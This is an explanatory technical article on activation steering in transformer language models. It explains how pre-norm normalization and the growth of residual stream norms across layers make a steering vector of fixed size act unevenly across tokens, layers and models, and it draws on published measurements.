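# Residual stream norms and why a steering vector of fixed size acts unevenly

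## The residual stream, normalization and steering vectors

Activation steering changes a language model's output without retraining it. A researcher picks a trait or a topic, computes a vector that corresponds to it, and adds that vector to the model's internal state as the model processes text. The researcher usually fixes the size of the addition, but the length of the internal state varies between layers, tokens, prompts and models. The same addition can therefore be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another.

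Most of the evidence on this comes from open-weight models, mainly those with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download these models' parameters and edit their internal state. The largest commercial systems may behave differently.

### One token through a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keeps a vector for each token from the embedding to the output and changes it step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is usually written h and has d coordinates, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones.

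The steps come in blocks, each with two sublayers. Attention brings in information from the streams of other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on one token's vector at a time. Each sublayer adds its output to h, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything the sublayers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a sublayer adds stays in the stream unless a later one removes it.

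Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give the equations for one block. In slightly simplified notation they are:

h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))

Norm is a normalization step, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention works on the rescaled copy, Norm(h), and the model adds the result to the original h. The model then normalizes a copy of this sum for the MLP and adds the MLP's output to the sum. Only the copies are rescaled, so the stream itself goes on to the next block at whatever length it has reached. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper on how models forget their prompts, points out that this design never normalizes the residual stream itself. The model applies one more normalization after the last block, just before the output layer turns the vector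 into a score for each possible next token.

This arrangement is called pre-norm. The original transformer was post-norm. It computed Norm(h + Attention(h)), which reset the length of the stream after every addition. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard and attributes the change to unstable training in post-norm models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained both kinds and found that the spread of values in the stream stays roughly constant with depth under post-norm and grows under pre-norm. A steering vector of fixed size would therefore be about as large, relative to the stream, in every layer of a post-norm model, but not in every layer of a pre-norm model.

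Kim and colleagues give Llama 3 as an example of plain pre-norm, and Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as open models that normalize a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. This normalization limits how much each sublayer can contribute, but the residual stream still carries the sum forward unnormalized.

### Norm, RMSNorm and LayerNorm

The length in question is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates:

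‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

For the residual stream at one layer and one token, this number is the residual norm. (The word "norm" thus does double duty in this literature, for the length of a vector and, in names like RMSNorm, for the operation that standardizes it.)

Most current open models standardize with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper replacement for an older operation, LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all of them and multiplies it by a learned gain g, one number per coordinate:

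RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

The root mean square is the Euclidean norm divided by √d. Leaving the gain aside, then, RMSNorm keeps the direction of h and sets its length to √d, which *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes as a projection onto a sphere of that radius. Take a toy stream with four coordinates, h = (3, 4, 0, 0). Its norm is 5 and its root mean square is 2.5, so the normalized copy is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), with length 2, the square root of 4. Now double h to (6, 8, 0, 0). The norm is 10, the root mean square is 5, and the copy is again (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The sublayer cannot distinguish the two cases. (In practice implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero, and the equality is then very slightly inexact.)

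LayerNorm has one step more. It first subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates, then divides by their standard deviation σ, and it usually has a learned offset b as well as the gain:

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · (hᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that subtracting the mean, as LayerNorm does, is the same as removing the component of h along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm then scales what remains to length √d, as in RMSNorm. They also passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven open models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that on average the residual vectors already have almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1). The two operations are therefore nearly equivalent for steering. The difference matters even less for newer models, since families including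 Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek use RMSNorm (*Bug or Feature²*, 2026).

In the same measurements, Gupta and colleagues found that normalization reduced the standard deviation of the norms by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model. In Llama 3 8B, where d is 4,096, normalization gives every vector a length of 64 before the gain. The gain then brings back a little variation because it stretches some coordinates more than others.

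A sublayer therefore receives practically the same input from a long residual vector as from a short one that points the same way. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that the computation in a pre-norm model depends far more on the direction of h than on its scale. Little in the forward computation holds the residual norm to any particular value, so training can leave it large in one place and small in another.

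### How a steering vector is made and added

Steering relies on a hypothesis with a good deal of support, that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of residual vectors. To find the direction for a given concept, researchers run the model on a set of positive examples, which show the concept, and on a set of negative ones, which lack it or show its opposite. They record the residual vector at one layer in every run and subtract one average from the other:

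v = (average h over the positive examples) − (average h over the negative examples)

Taking the difference is meant to cancel whatever the two sets have in common. To help with this, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single token. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question with two answers, one of which exhibits a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One prompt ends in the letter of that answer, and the other ends in the letter of the alternative. The steering vector is the difference in residual vectors at the answer letter, averaged over the pairs.

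Applying the vector takes one line:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the coefficient, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Every later block only adds to the stream, so the term αv remains in it alongside h through to the output, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues note. It can also change what the later sublayers add. Panickssery and colleagues steered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and measured the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts being modified) on 50 held-out questions. It was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. For sycophancy, the probability was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with α = 1 and 0.56 with α = −1, so adding the vector slightly lowered the probability it was meant to raise.

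Additive steering in this form dates from 2023. Earlier researchers had also altered activations, but they found the alteration with gradient descent or a separately trained classifier. Activation addition, introduced by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, needs neither. It takes a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, and adds the difference back, multiplied by a coefficient. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, a vector made from the word "weddings" raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which uses hundreds of pairs because a single pair gave a noisy vector that did not work consistently for different behaviours.

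The one-line rule doesn't specify the layer, the token positions, the coefficient, or whether to rescale v to length 1 before using it. Researchers have made quite different choices. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who study how the effect of steering depends on α, add the vector at every position of the prompt. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) train models to detect when they are being steered, and add the vector at only one position.

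| | Layer | Token positions | Coefficient | Length of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | found by search | some positions of the prompt | usually below 15 | as computed |
| Panickssery and colleagues | 13 in the 7B model, 14 or 15 in the 13B | all positions after the user's prompt | −1 and 1 in the layer search, a wider range afterwards | equal across behaviours, free to differ across layers |
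| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | a middle layer in the main experiments | all positions of the prompt | up to 200 | as computed, with some unit-length runs |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | about two-thirds of the way up | last token of the prompt | 0.5 to 16 in training | as computed |

### What the coefficient measures

The coefficients in the table are not all in the same unit. The vector added to the stream has length |α| · ‖v‖. If v has length 1, this length is |α|. If v is a raw difference of means, α is measured in multiples of ‖v‖, which depends on the data. For example, a coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 24 if the raw difference has length 12, but a vector of length 2 if the same direction is scaled to unit length.

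Fonseca Rivera and Africa keep their vectors "deliberately unnormalized", so each concept's vector has the length that its own activations produced. After training, their version of Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections at coefficients below 1 and more than 90% of them at 2. This threshold is in multiples of ‖v‖, so without the lengths of the vectors nobody can convert it into a distance in the residual stream or compare it with a coefficient of 2 for a unit vector. When they compared different ways of extracting a vector, they did rescale everything to a common length, since otherwise a method that gives longer vectors could have looked like a better one.

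A raw steering vector is an average of the differences between paired examples, and its length varies with how much those differences cancel. This has little to do with how strongly a model represents a concept at any one moment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared many datasets and found that the differences for individual pairs have similar lengths from one dataset to the next, while the lengths of the averages differ widely. Suppose two pairs each give a difference of length 10. Their average has length 10 if the differences point the same way, 7.1 if they are at right angles, and zero if they point in opposite directions. A dataset with consistent examples therefore gives a longer vector than one with inconsistent examples, and the same α adds very different amounts.

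The raw vector still has two advantages. Adding v once to the average negative example gives exactly the average positive example, so α = 1 has a meaning that it lacks with a unit vector. The raw vector will also probably be longer where the stream is longer, which would offset part of the variation between layers. Panickssery and colleagues followed similar reasoning when they equalized the lengths of their vectors across behaviours but left the differences between layers alone. They wanted to preserve what they call a "natural norm", since the residual norm grows with depth. They acknowledge that they searched for the best layer with one constant multiplier, and that other layers might have done better with multipliers of their own.

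Scaling a steering vector v to unit length removes the effect of its arbitrary norm ‖v‖, and the researcher then chooses a length. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does this and bases the length on the average norm of the model's own activations. But according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of steering experiments in several model families, researchers conventionally report coefficients in raw activation units and don't adjust them between models, even though the residual norm increases with model size.

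Whichever convention they pick, researchers usually fix the length of αv in advance and add the vector at every steered token. A more informative number is the relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the residual norm, |α| · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖. An addition of length 10 has a relative strength of 0.1 where the stream has norm 100, and of 2 where it has norm 5. The researcher controls only the numerator, so the relative strength of a constant αv changes with ‖h‖.

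## How normalization turns a fixed addition into an uneven one

How far a fixed addition turns the residual stream depends only on the addition's relative strength and the concept score, which is the cosine between the stream and the steering direction. The derivation uses only Pythagoras' theorem.

### The angle and the length after an addition

Scale the steering vector v to length 1 and call the result s, so that α is now the length of the addition. For a token with residual vector h, write r for the residual norm and c for the concept score. The score is 1 if h points along s, 0 if the two are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use r and c to split the residual vector into a part along s and a part perpendicular to it:

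h = rc · s + r√(1 − c²) · u

Here u is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to s. The part along u is everything the stream holds at this token apart from the steering direction. Adding αs leaves that part alone and changes the coefficient of s:

h + αs = (rc + α) · s + r√(1 − c²) · u

The two parts are at right angles, so the new length is

r_new = √((rc + α)² + r²(1 − c²)) = √(r² + 2rcα + α²)

and the new concept score is the part along s divided by this length:

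c_new = (rc + α) / √(r² + 2rcα + α²)

If we divide the top and bottom of the last formula by r and write k for the relative strength α/r, it becomes (c + k) / √(1 + 2ck + k²). The residual norm now appears only in k, so two tokens with the same concept score turn by the same angle when α is the same fraction of their norms. If α is fixed and their norms differ, they turn by different angles.

The simplest case is c = 0, where the stream starts out perpendicular to the steering direction. Then h and αs are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the state turns by arctan(α/r). This is a reasonable first guess for a token unrelated to the concept, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. (Real residual vectors are not spread out at random, so their scores can be further from zero.)

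This example adds a vector of length 20 to each of four tokens with c = 0. The norms are illustrative, but the first token of a prompt in Llama and Qwen models does have a far larger norm than later tokens.

| Residual norm r | Relative strength α/r | Turn toward s | Length after the addition | Old content kept after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 63.4° | 22.4 (2.24 times) | 45% |
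| 50 | 0.4 | 21.8° | 53.9 (1.08 times) | 93% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 11.3° | 102.0 (1.02 times) | 98% |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.6° | 2,000.1 (1.00 times) | practically all |

At r = 10, the old content still has length 10 after the addition, but the whole vector is now 22.4 long. The next normalization gives every vector the same length, so in the copy that the sublayer receives, the old content is only 45% as long as it would have been without the addition. In a model with d = 4,096, where the normalized copy has length 64 before the gain, the same addition of length 20 produces a component along s of length 57 for the shortest of the four vectors, and of 24, 13 and 0.6 for the other three in order of increasing length.

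A larger coefficient does not solve this, because an α large enough to turn the long vectors removes most of what the short ones still have of their old content. Turning the token with norm 2,000 by 21.8° takes an α of 800, but that turns the token with norm 10 by 89.3° and leaves it about 1% of its old content. The turn also levels off as α grows, because a state with c = 0 cannot turn more than 90°. Doubling α from 20 to 40 nearly doubles the turn for the token with norm 100, from 11.3° to 21.8°, but increases it only from 63.4° to 76.0° for the token with norm 10.

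### The derivative of RMSNorm

For additions that are small compared with r, the derivative of RMSNorm shows the same dependence without any angles. Add a small change δ to h. To first order, the norm becomes r + (h · δ)/r, where h · δ is the dot product. Dividing h + δ by this new norm and multiplying by √d gives, without the gain,

RMSNorm(h + δ) ≈ RMSNorm(h) + (√d / r) · (δ − ((h · δ) / r²) h)

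Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write this derivative as a matrix, with I for the identity:

J = (√d / r) · (I − hhᵀ / r²)

The bracket is a projection that removes the part of the change along h, because that part only alters the vector's length, which normalization undoes. The factor in front divides the rest by the residual norm. Jaca and colleagues point out that if an earlier sublayer has tripled the vector's length, a given change is a third as large after the next normalization as it would otherwise have been. LayerNorm has the same derivative, applied to the vector after its mean is subtracted.

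For steering, the change is αs, and the normalized copy moves by about

√d · (α/r) · √(1 − c²)

With d = 4,096 and c = 0, this comes to 0.64 for the token with norm 2,000 and 12.8 for the one with norm 100, close to the exact distances of 0.64 and 12.6. For the token with norm 10, the formula gives 128 but the exact distance is 67, because the copy moves along the surface of a sphere and a straight-line estimate overshoots. The derivative is therefore a good approximation only for weak steering, and strong steering requires the arctangent.

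The learned gain changes this slightly. In the exact derivative, given in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), the gain multiplies each coordinate of the result. A steering direction that lies mostly in coordinates with a large gain therefore reaches the sublayer stronger than the formula predicts, and otherwise weaker. The gain doesn't change the division by the norm. During training, the derivative matrix also multiplies the gradients passed back through the layer, so a longer residual vector passes smaller gradients to earlier layers. The paper gives this as a reason why training might make a few tokens' norms very large.

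Jaca and colleagues also made tiny changes to one token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tracked how far the later states moved. In the middle layers, the distance grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the original change (a power-law fit gave an exponent of 0.993, where 1 is exact proportion). Steering vectors are usually much larger than these changes, and the proportionality may not hold for them.

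### Tokens that already lean toward the concept, or away from it

Because of the factor √(1 − c²), a small addition moves the normalized copy less when the stream already points nearly along the steering vector or nearly opposite to it. For larger additions, the sign of c also matters.

Suppose again that r = 50 and α = 20. For a token with c = 0.5, which already leans toward the concept, the addition reduces the angle to s from 60° to 43.9°, a turn of 16.1°, and increases the length from 50 to 62.4. For a token with c = −0.5, which leans away from the concept, the angle falls from 120° to 96.6°, a turn of 23.4°, and the length drops to 43.6 because the addition cancels part of the token's component along s. The token with c = 0 turned 21.8°, so of the three, the opposed token turns most and the aligned token least. The opposed token still leans slightly away from the concept, with a new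 score of −0.11, while the aligned token's score rises to 0.72.

When α is smaller than r, the addition can turn a state by at most arcsin(α/r), here 23.6°, which happens at c = −α/r. A state that points exactly along or against s changes only in length. If α is larger than r, a state that points exactly against s reverses direction.

A single value of α should therefore produce a spread of concept scores over the tokens of a text. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this on seven open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering each one three-quarters of the way up its layers. They searched for the α that brought the average concept score to a target. The scores of individual tokens were spread widely around that target, whereas methods that compute a separate coefficient for each token had almost no spread. The α required also varied a great deal between models, and Gemma 2 needed a much wider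 search than the others. The unevenness should be worse over a prompt than over generated text, since in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the standard deviation of the residual norm is 140% of the mean among all prompt tokens and only 12.5% among generated ones.

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed an α of 5 to 25 for effective steering, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed considerably more. The paper links this difference to Qwen's generally higher residual norms. It also reports that the strength of a tense or aspect feature stays roughly constant relative to the norm from layer to layer, so later layers need a proportionally larger α. The difference between the models is in the direction the formula predicts, but it is weak evidence by itself because there are only two models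 and they differ in many other ways.

### Why length matters although every sublayer normalizes

The length of the residual stream vector h has almost no effect on a sublayer's input, but it does limit how far the sublayer's output can turn h. The model adds that output to the unnormalized h, so the same output turns a longer h less.

The formulas for a steering vector apply equally to a sublayer's output. An output of length 5, perpendicular to the stream, turns a stream of length 10 by 26.6°, one of length 100 by 2.9°, and one of length 2,000 by 0.1°. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that a sublayer cannot correct for this, because normalization has removed the token's norm from the sublayer's input. Training can fit the size of its outputs to the average norm at that depth, but the outputs will then be too small for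 tokens with unusually long vectors and too large for tokens with unusually short ones. A researcher who steers with a single α has the same problem, and training has not fitted that α to the average norm.

Figliolia and Millidge designed a transformer that avoids this dependence on length. It stores the stream's length separately from its direction and rescales each layer's output to turn the stream by a controlled amount, whatever its length. Their models reached a lower training loss than ordinary transformers, and the advantage grew with depth. This suggests that the dependence on length affects what ordinary models can do. But the design also makes other changes, such as removing the part of each output that is parallel to the stream, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

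In ordinary models, the influence of the sublayers varies a lot with depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems and divided the length of each sublayer's output by the length of the stream. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues note that most models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for later layers to compensate for a longer stream by using larger weights. Later layers probably interfere less with a steering vector added in the second half of such a model than with one added in the first half.

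Steering changes the length of the stream as well as its direction, and so it also changes how much the later layers can do. The token with norm 10 has norm 22.4 after an addition of length 20, and a perpendicular output of length 5 now turns it by 12.6° instead of 26.6°. Among the four tokens in the table, this one turns the most under steering, and it also becomes much harder for later sublayers to turn back. For opposed tokens it is the other way round. The token with c = −0.5 became shorter, so any given output from a later sublayer turns it further than before. (The outputs themselves will usually change too, because the sublayers now receive a different direction.)

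The mechanism is easier to isolate when only the length of h changes, as when h is multiplied by 1.2 at one layer. Everything after that point normalizes the stream before using it, so the multiplication can affect the model's output only by changing the stream's size relative to what later sublayers add to it. Multiplying h after the last block would have no effect.

Aparin and Gaintseva ran nearly this experiment. They turned each residual vector to a fixed concept score of 0.7 and varied only its length. Making the vector 20% longer, rather than keeping its original length, lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. Results on the steering tasks varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points over the lengths they tried. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for content unrelated to the concept. But the normalized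 copy contains that content in the same proportion at either length, so if this explanation is right, the benefit must come from later additions displacing less of the existing content when the vector is longer.

### How the model responds to a given turn

How much a 20° turn of the vector changes the text depends on the model and can't be calculated from the geometry alone.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned the residual vector at an early layer toward a chosen direction by a set angle, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the state moved near the end of the model. They tested six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Small turns had little effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. Beyond some angle the response rose, and that angle depended on the direction. In Gemma 2 9B, turns toward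 concept directions such as gender and wealth mostly had a larger effect than equal turns toward random directions. They computed these concept directions from contrasting prompts, as is done for a steering vector. Measured by the change in next-token probabilities, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least sensitive ones. So an 11° turn toward one concept may well do more than a 22° turn toward another.

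The effect of a turn also depends on where the residual vector starts. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's residual vector to another's, just after the first layer, and recorded the output along the way. The output stayed almost the same over long stretches, separated by boundaries where it changed abruptly. These boundaries were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. If steering turns two tokens' vectors by different angles, the difference can disappear in the output when neither vector crosses a boundary, and can become far larger when only one does. The effects on the output can therefore be more or less uneven than the turns in the table.

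Even vectors at the same angle to a concept can have different effects. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that concepts overlap, so a steering vector nearly always includes components of other concepts as well as the intended one. Depending on the input, those other components can help the intended concept emerge or hold it back. From experiments on 100 concepts and several models, they conclude that the size of these other components is predictable but their effect on an individual input is not.

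Normalization cannot be the only reason one coefficient suits some inputs better than others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model without normalization, in which the output scores are a linear function of the residual vector. In that model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α increases, and the α at which it peaks still varies with context.

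## How residual norms grow from layer to layer

In most pre-norm models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a steering vector of fixed size is smaller relative to the stream the later it is added. This growth is well documented in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model in which Turner and colleagues steered completions toward weddings. Its residual norm rises by about 4.5% per layer on average between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, the norm doubles about every 16 layers and reaches about 4.9 times its layer-5 value by layer 41.

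The measurement covers dozens of prompts, most of them texts that GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training data. It leaves out position 0, which holds an end-of-text marker whose norm is much larger and changes differently across layers. For the other tokens, the norm forms a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means it grows by a roughly constant percentage per layer.

The norm also grows steadily in Meta's OPT models. In GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers, the percentage growth per layer increases with depth, and the norm ends up roughly eight times as large as it began. But in some of EleutherAI's Pythia and GPT-Neo models, the norm falls in the later layers. The norm therefore usually grows with depth in pre-norm models, but the design does not guarantee it.

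Papers on training usually report the variance of the coordinates instead of the norm. If the coordinates average zero, the variance is ‖h‖²/d, so when the norm grows 4.5% per layer, the variance grows about 9.2%.

### Why the norm grows

Some growth would occur even if every layer wrote outputs of the same size. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short calculation. Suppose that each of L layers adds a vector of length 1, and that the directions of these vectors are independent. Their squared lengths then add up on average:

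E‖h‖² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = L

The norm is therefore about √L, which grows too slowly to match GPT-2 XL. It would increase by a factor of √(41/5), or about 2.9, between layers 5 and 41, and its growth rate would fall to about 1.2% per layer by layer 41.

But an output of length 1 has little influence on a stream of length √L. The paper argues that the next layer needs an output about as long as the stream to overwrite what is there, so training should favour longer outputs in later layers. If each layer's output is a constant fraction of the current norm, the norm grows exponentially.

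Growth also depends on the direction of each block's output. To increase the stream's norm by 4.5%, the output must be at least 4.5% as long as the stream, which is enough only if the two point the same way. A perpendicular output would have to be about 30% as long, because √(1.045² − 1) ≈ 0.30. In GPT-2 XL, perpendicular outputs of the actual lengths would produce much less growth than is observed, so the outputs must point partly along the existing stream.

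A sublayer's output keeps pace with the stream's growth, which is puzzling because the sublayer's normalized input does not get longer. One possible explanation is that later layers have weights that produce longer outputs. Another is that some property of the stream, such as the number of features present, could survive normalization and make the outputs longer. Suppose two inputs have the same length, but one strongly activates a single neuron and the other strongly activates two. If each neuron's output levels off at 1, the two results have lengths of 1 and 1.41.

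Random inputs help to separate these explanations. If the weights are responsible, random vectors with the same length and other properties in every layer should produce longer outputs in later layers. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP outputs for such vectors grow by about 4.5% per layer in layers 30 to 43. For attention, the evidence comes from the matrices that determine what a head copies from one token to another. Their Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) rises with depth at about the same rate as the actual attention outputs.

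Both results support the weights as the cause of the growth, but neither test reproduces the real outputs. Random inputs give attention outputs that are about five times too long, and they activate about four times as many MLP neurons as real inputs do. The MLP weight matrices also grow much more slowly than 4.5% per layer. Some of the growth in the MLP outputs seems to come from a rise in the share of active neurons between about layer 5 and layer 20.

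Training may produce such weights because a later sublayer can overshadow old content more easily than it can cancel it. To cancel a component, the sublayer has to write the same component with the opposite sign and the right length, but it reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and doesn't have access to the residual norm. Suppose the component makes up a fifth of the normalized copy's length. It is then 10 long if the residual norm is 50 and 20 long if the norm is 100. An output of length 10 in the opposite direction cancels the whole component in the first case but only half of it in the second. Writing new content at a greater length reduces the old content's share in both cases.

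This is still a guess, and the Pythia and GPT-Neo models whose norms fall are evidence against a strong version of it. A norm can fall only if some outputs partly cancel what is already in the stream. Perhaps these models can predict the residual norm from other information well enough to produce outputs that do this.

Weight decay should discourage the growth in residual norms, but training code often exempts the learned gains in the normalization steps. A larger gain can then give the sublayer a larger input without incurring a penalty. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* identifies these gains as the likely source of the larger outputs.

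### Growth in newer models

Research on training also studies this growth as part of the curse of depth, a problem in which the stream's norm becomes so large that the later layers contribute little. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained pre-norm models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, keeping the other architectural settings the same. The variance at the last layer was substantially higher in the deeper models.

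They also replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation, and counted the layer as effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%. Only 18 of the 32 layers (56%) in the deepest model were effective, compared with at least 75% of the layers in the 12-layer model. Perplexity still fell slightly, from 13.72 with 12 layers to 13.47 with 32.

Residual norms grow exponentially in GPT-2 XL, but it is less clear that they do in newer models. Muhtar and colleagues describe the growth in variance as typically sub-exponential, although the theorem they use to explain the curse of depth assumes exponential growth. Csordás and colleagues found that the length of sublayer outputs relative to the stream drops around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, which also suggests a slowdown. If growth slows, moving a steering vector by ten layers changes its relative strength more in the first half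 of a model than in most of the second half.

Current models may also grow more slowly overall than GPT-2 XL. Muhtar and colleagues found lower variance with stronger weight decay, longer training texts, grouped-query attention (in which several attention heads share keys and values) and mixture-of-experts layers (which use only part of their parameters for each token). They regard all four as forms of sparsity. Longer texts, for instance, let attention average over more tokens, so independent variations cancel. They support this with a bound for a simplified residual network:

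Var(h_L) ≤ Var(h_0) · (1 + √(aρ))^(2L)

Here *a* limits how much a layer's weights amplify its input, and ρ limits the share of the input that gets through. With *a* = 0.01, the bound allows the norm to grow by nearly 10% per layer if ρ is close to 1, but by only 5% if ρ is 0.25. Muhtar and colleagues present this network as an abstract stand-in for a transformer, so the bound shows how sparsity could slow the growth, but it doesn't predict the rate in any real model.

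The output normalization in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 limits the growth more directly. With d = 4,096 and a gain of 1, every sublayer output has length 64. If the outputs are roughly perpendicular to one another, the norm after n sublayers is about 64√n, ignoring the embedding. The norm is then about 286 after 10 blocks (20 sublayers) and 572 after 40 blocks, so it doubles over 30 blocks. Growth of 4.5% per block would multiply it by 3.7 over the same span. The norm can still vary a good deal between layers in these models, because training can raise the learned gains in later layers and because outputs that point the same way add up faster than perpendicular ones.

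Another remedy, LayerNorm scaling, multiplies the normalized copy at layer l by 1/√l, so later sublayers receive smaller inputs. Some experimental designs keep the stream itself normalized, as post-norm models did.

### A coefficient tuned at one layer

In a model whose residual stream norm grows by 4.5% per layer, a unit steering vector needs a coefficient of α = 37 at layer 40 to match the relative strength of α = 10 at layer 10. A coefficient that works well at one layer may therefore be too weak at later layers and too strong at earlier ones.

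*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* offers fairly direct evidence, because its tense and aspect vectors all have unit length and its search covers every layer. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the best α tended to rise with depth, and so did the average residual norm at the last token. Effective values in Qwen ranged from 100 to 250, far above those in Llama. In one of the tasks, the prompt asked for any single sentence, and the search found these settings to be best:

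| Steering target | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | layer 13, α = 5 | layer 20, α = 100 |
| Aspect | layer 19, α = 15 | layer 21, α = 150 |

Qwen's best layers are later than Llama's, but depth can explain only a small part of the difference in α. At 4.5% norm growth per layer, seven more layers would raise the required α by about 36%, while the best α for tense is 20 times as large in Qwen as in Llama. For aspect, the best layers are only two apart, and the best α still differs by a factor of 10. Qwen's higher norms would fit these results, although the paper did not test this by rescaling the vectors to each model's norm.

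In the two tasks that gave the model worked examples, the search for Qwen started at α = 200, which was usually the best value, so smaller coefficients might have done as well or better. The best settings for Llama don't show a clean trend with depth. With simple addition, the best α for tense was 15 at layer 11 in one task and 5 at layer 13 in the other two. The study bases its claim about depth on the full search over layers and coefficients, and the task clearly matters too.

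A study of output length found a sharper difference between layers. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. The probe's weights divide into one vector for each layer. To steer the model at a given layer, they scaled that layer's vector to unit length and added it at every position during generation. They tested layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 grade-school maths problems. A positive α should lengthen the answers and a negative one should shorten them. The table gives the typical length relative to the unsteered answer, with the share of answers that reached the 1,024-token limit in brackets.

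| α | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.09 (0%) | 0.23 (0.2%) | 0.65 (0%) |
| −4 | 0.60 (0.6%) | 0.71 (0%) | 0.94 (0.2%) |
| +4 | 0.83 (0.8%) | 3.25 (67.1%) | 1.05 (0.7%) |
| +8 | 2.98 (82.5%) | 4.77 (99.9%) | 1.21 (2.1%) |

At layer 24, every coefficient in the table changed the answer length moderately and in the intended direction. The same coefficients had much larger effects at the earlier layers and often damaged the answers. With α = −8, the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered answers was about 1.4 at layer 24, close to the 1.2 for unsteered answers. Perplexity rose to about 6 at layer 16 and 29 at layer 8, where the average answer was only 22 tokens long.

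Smaller residual norms at the earlier layers would help explain this pattern, but Merzouk and colleagues did not measure the norms, and norm growth is probably not the whole explanation. With α = 4 at layer 16, 67% of answers reached the length limit, but only 58% did even with α = 12 at layer 24. For norm growth alone to explain this, the norm would have to roughly triple in eight layers, or grow about 15% per layer. At GPT-2 XL's rate, it would grow by only 42% over those eight layers.

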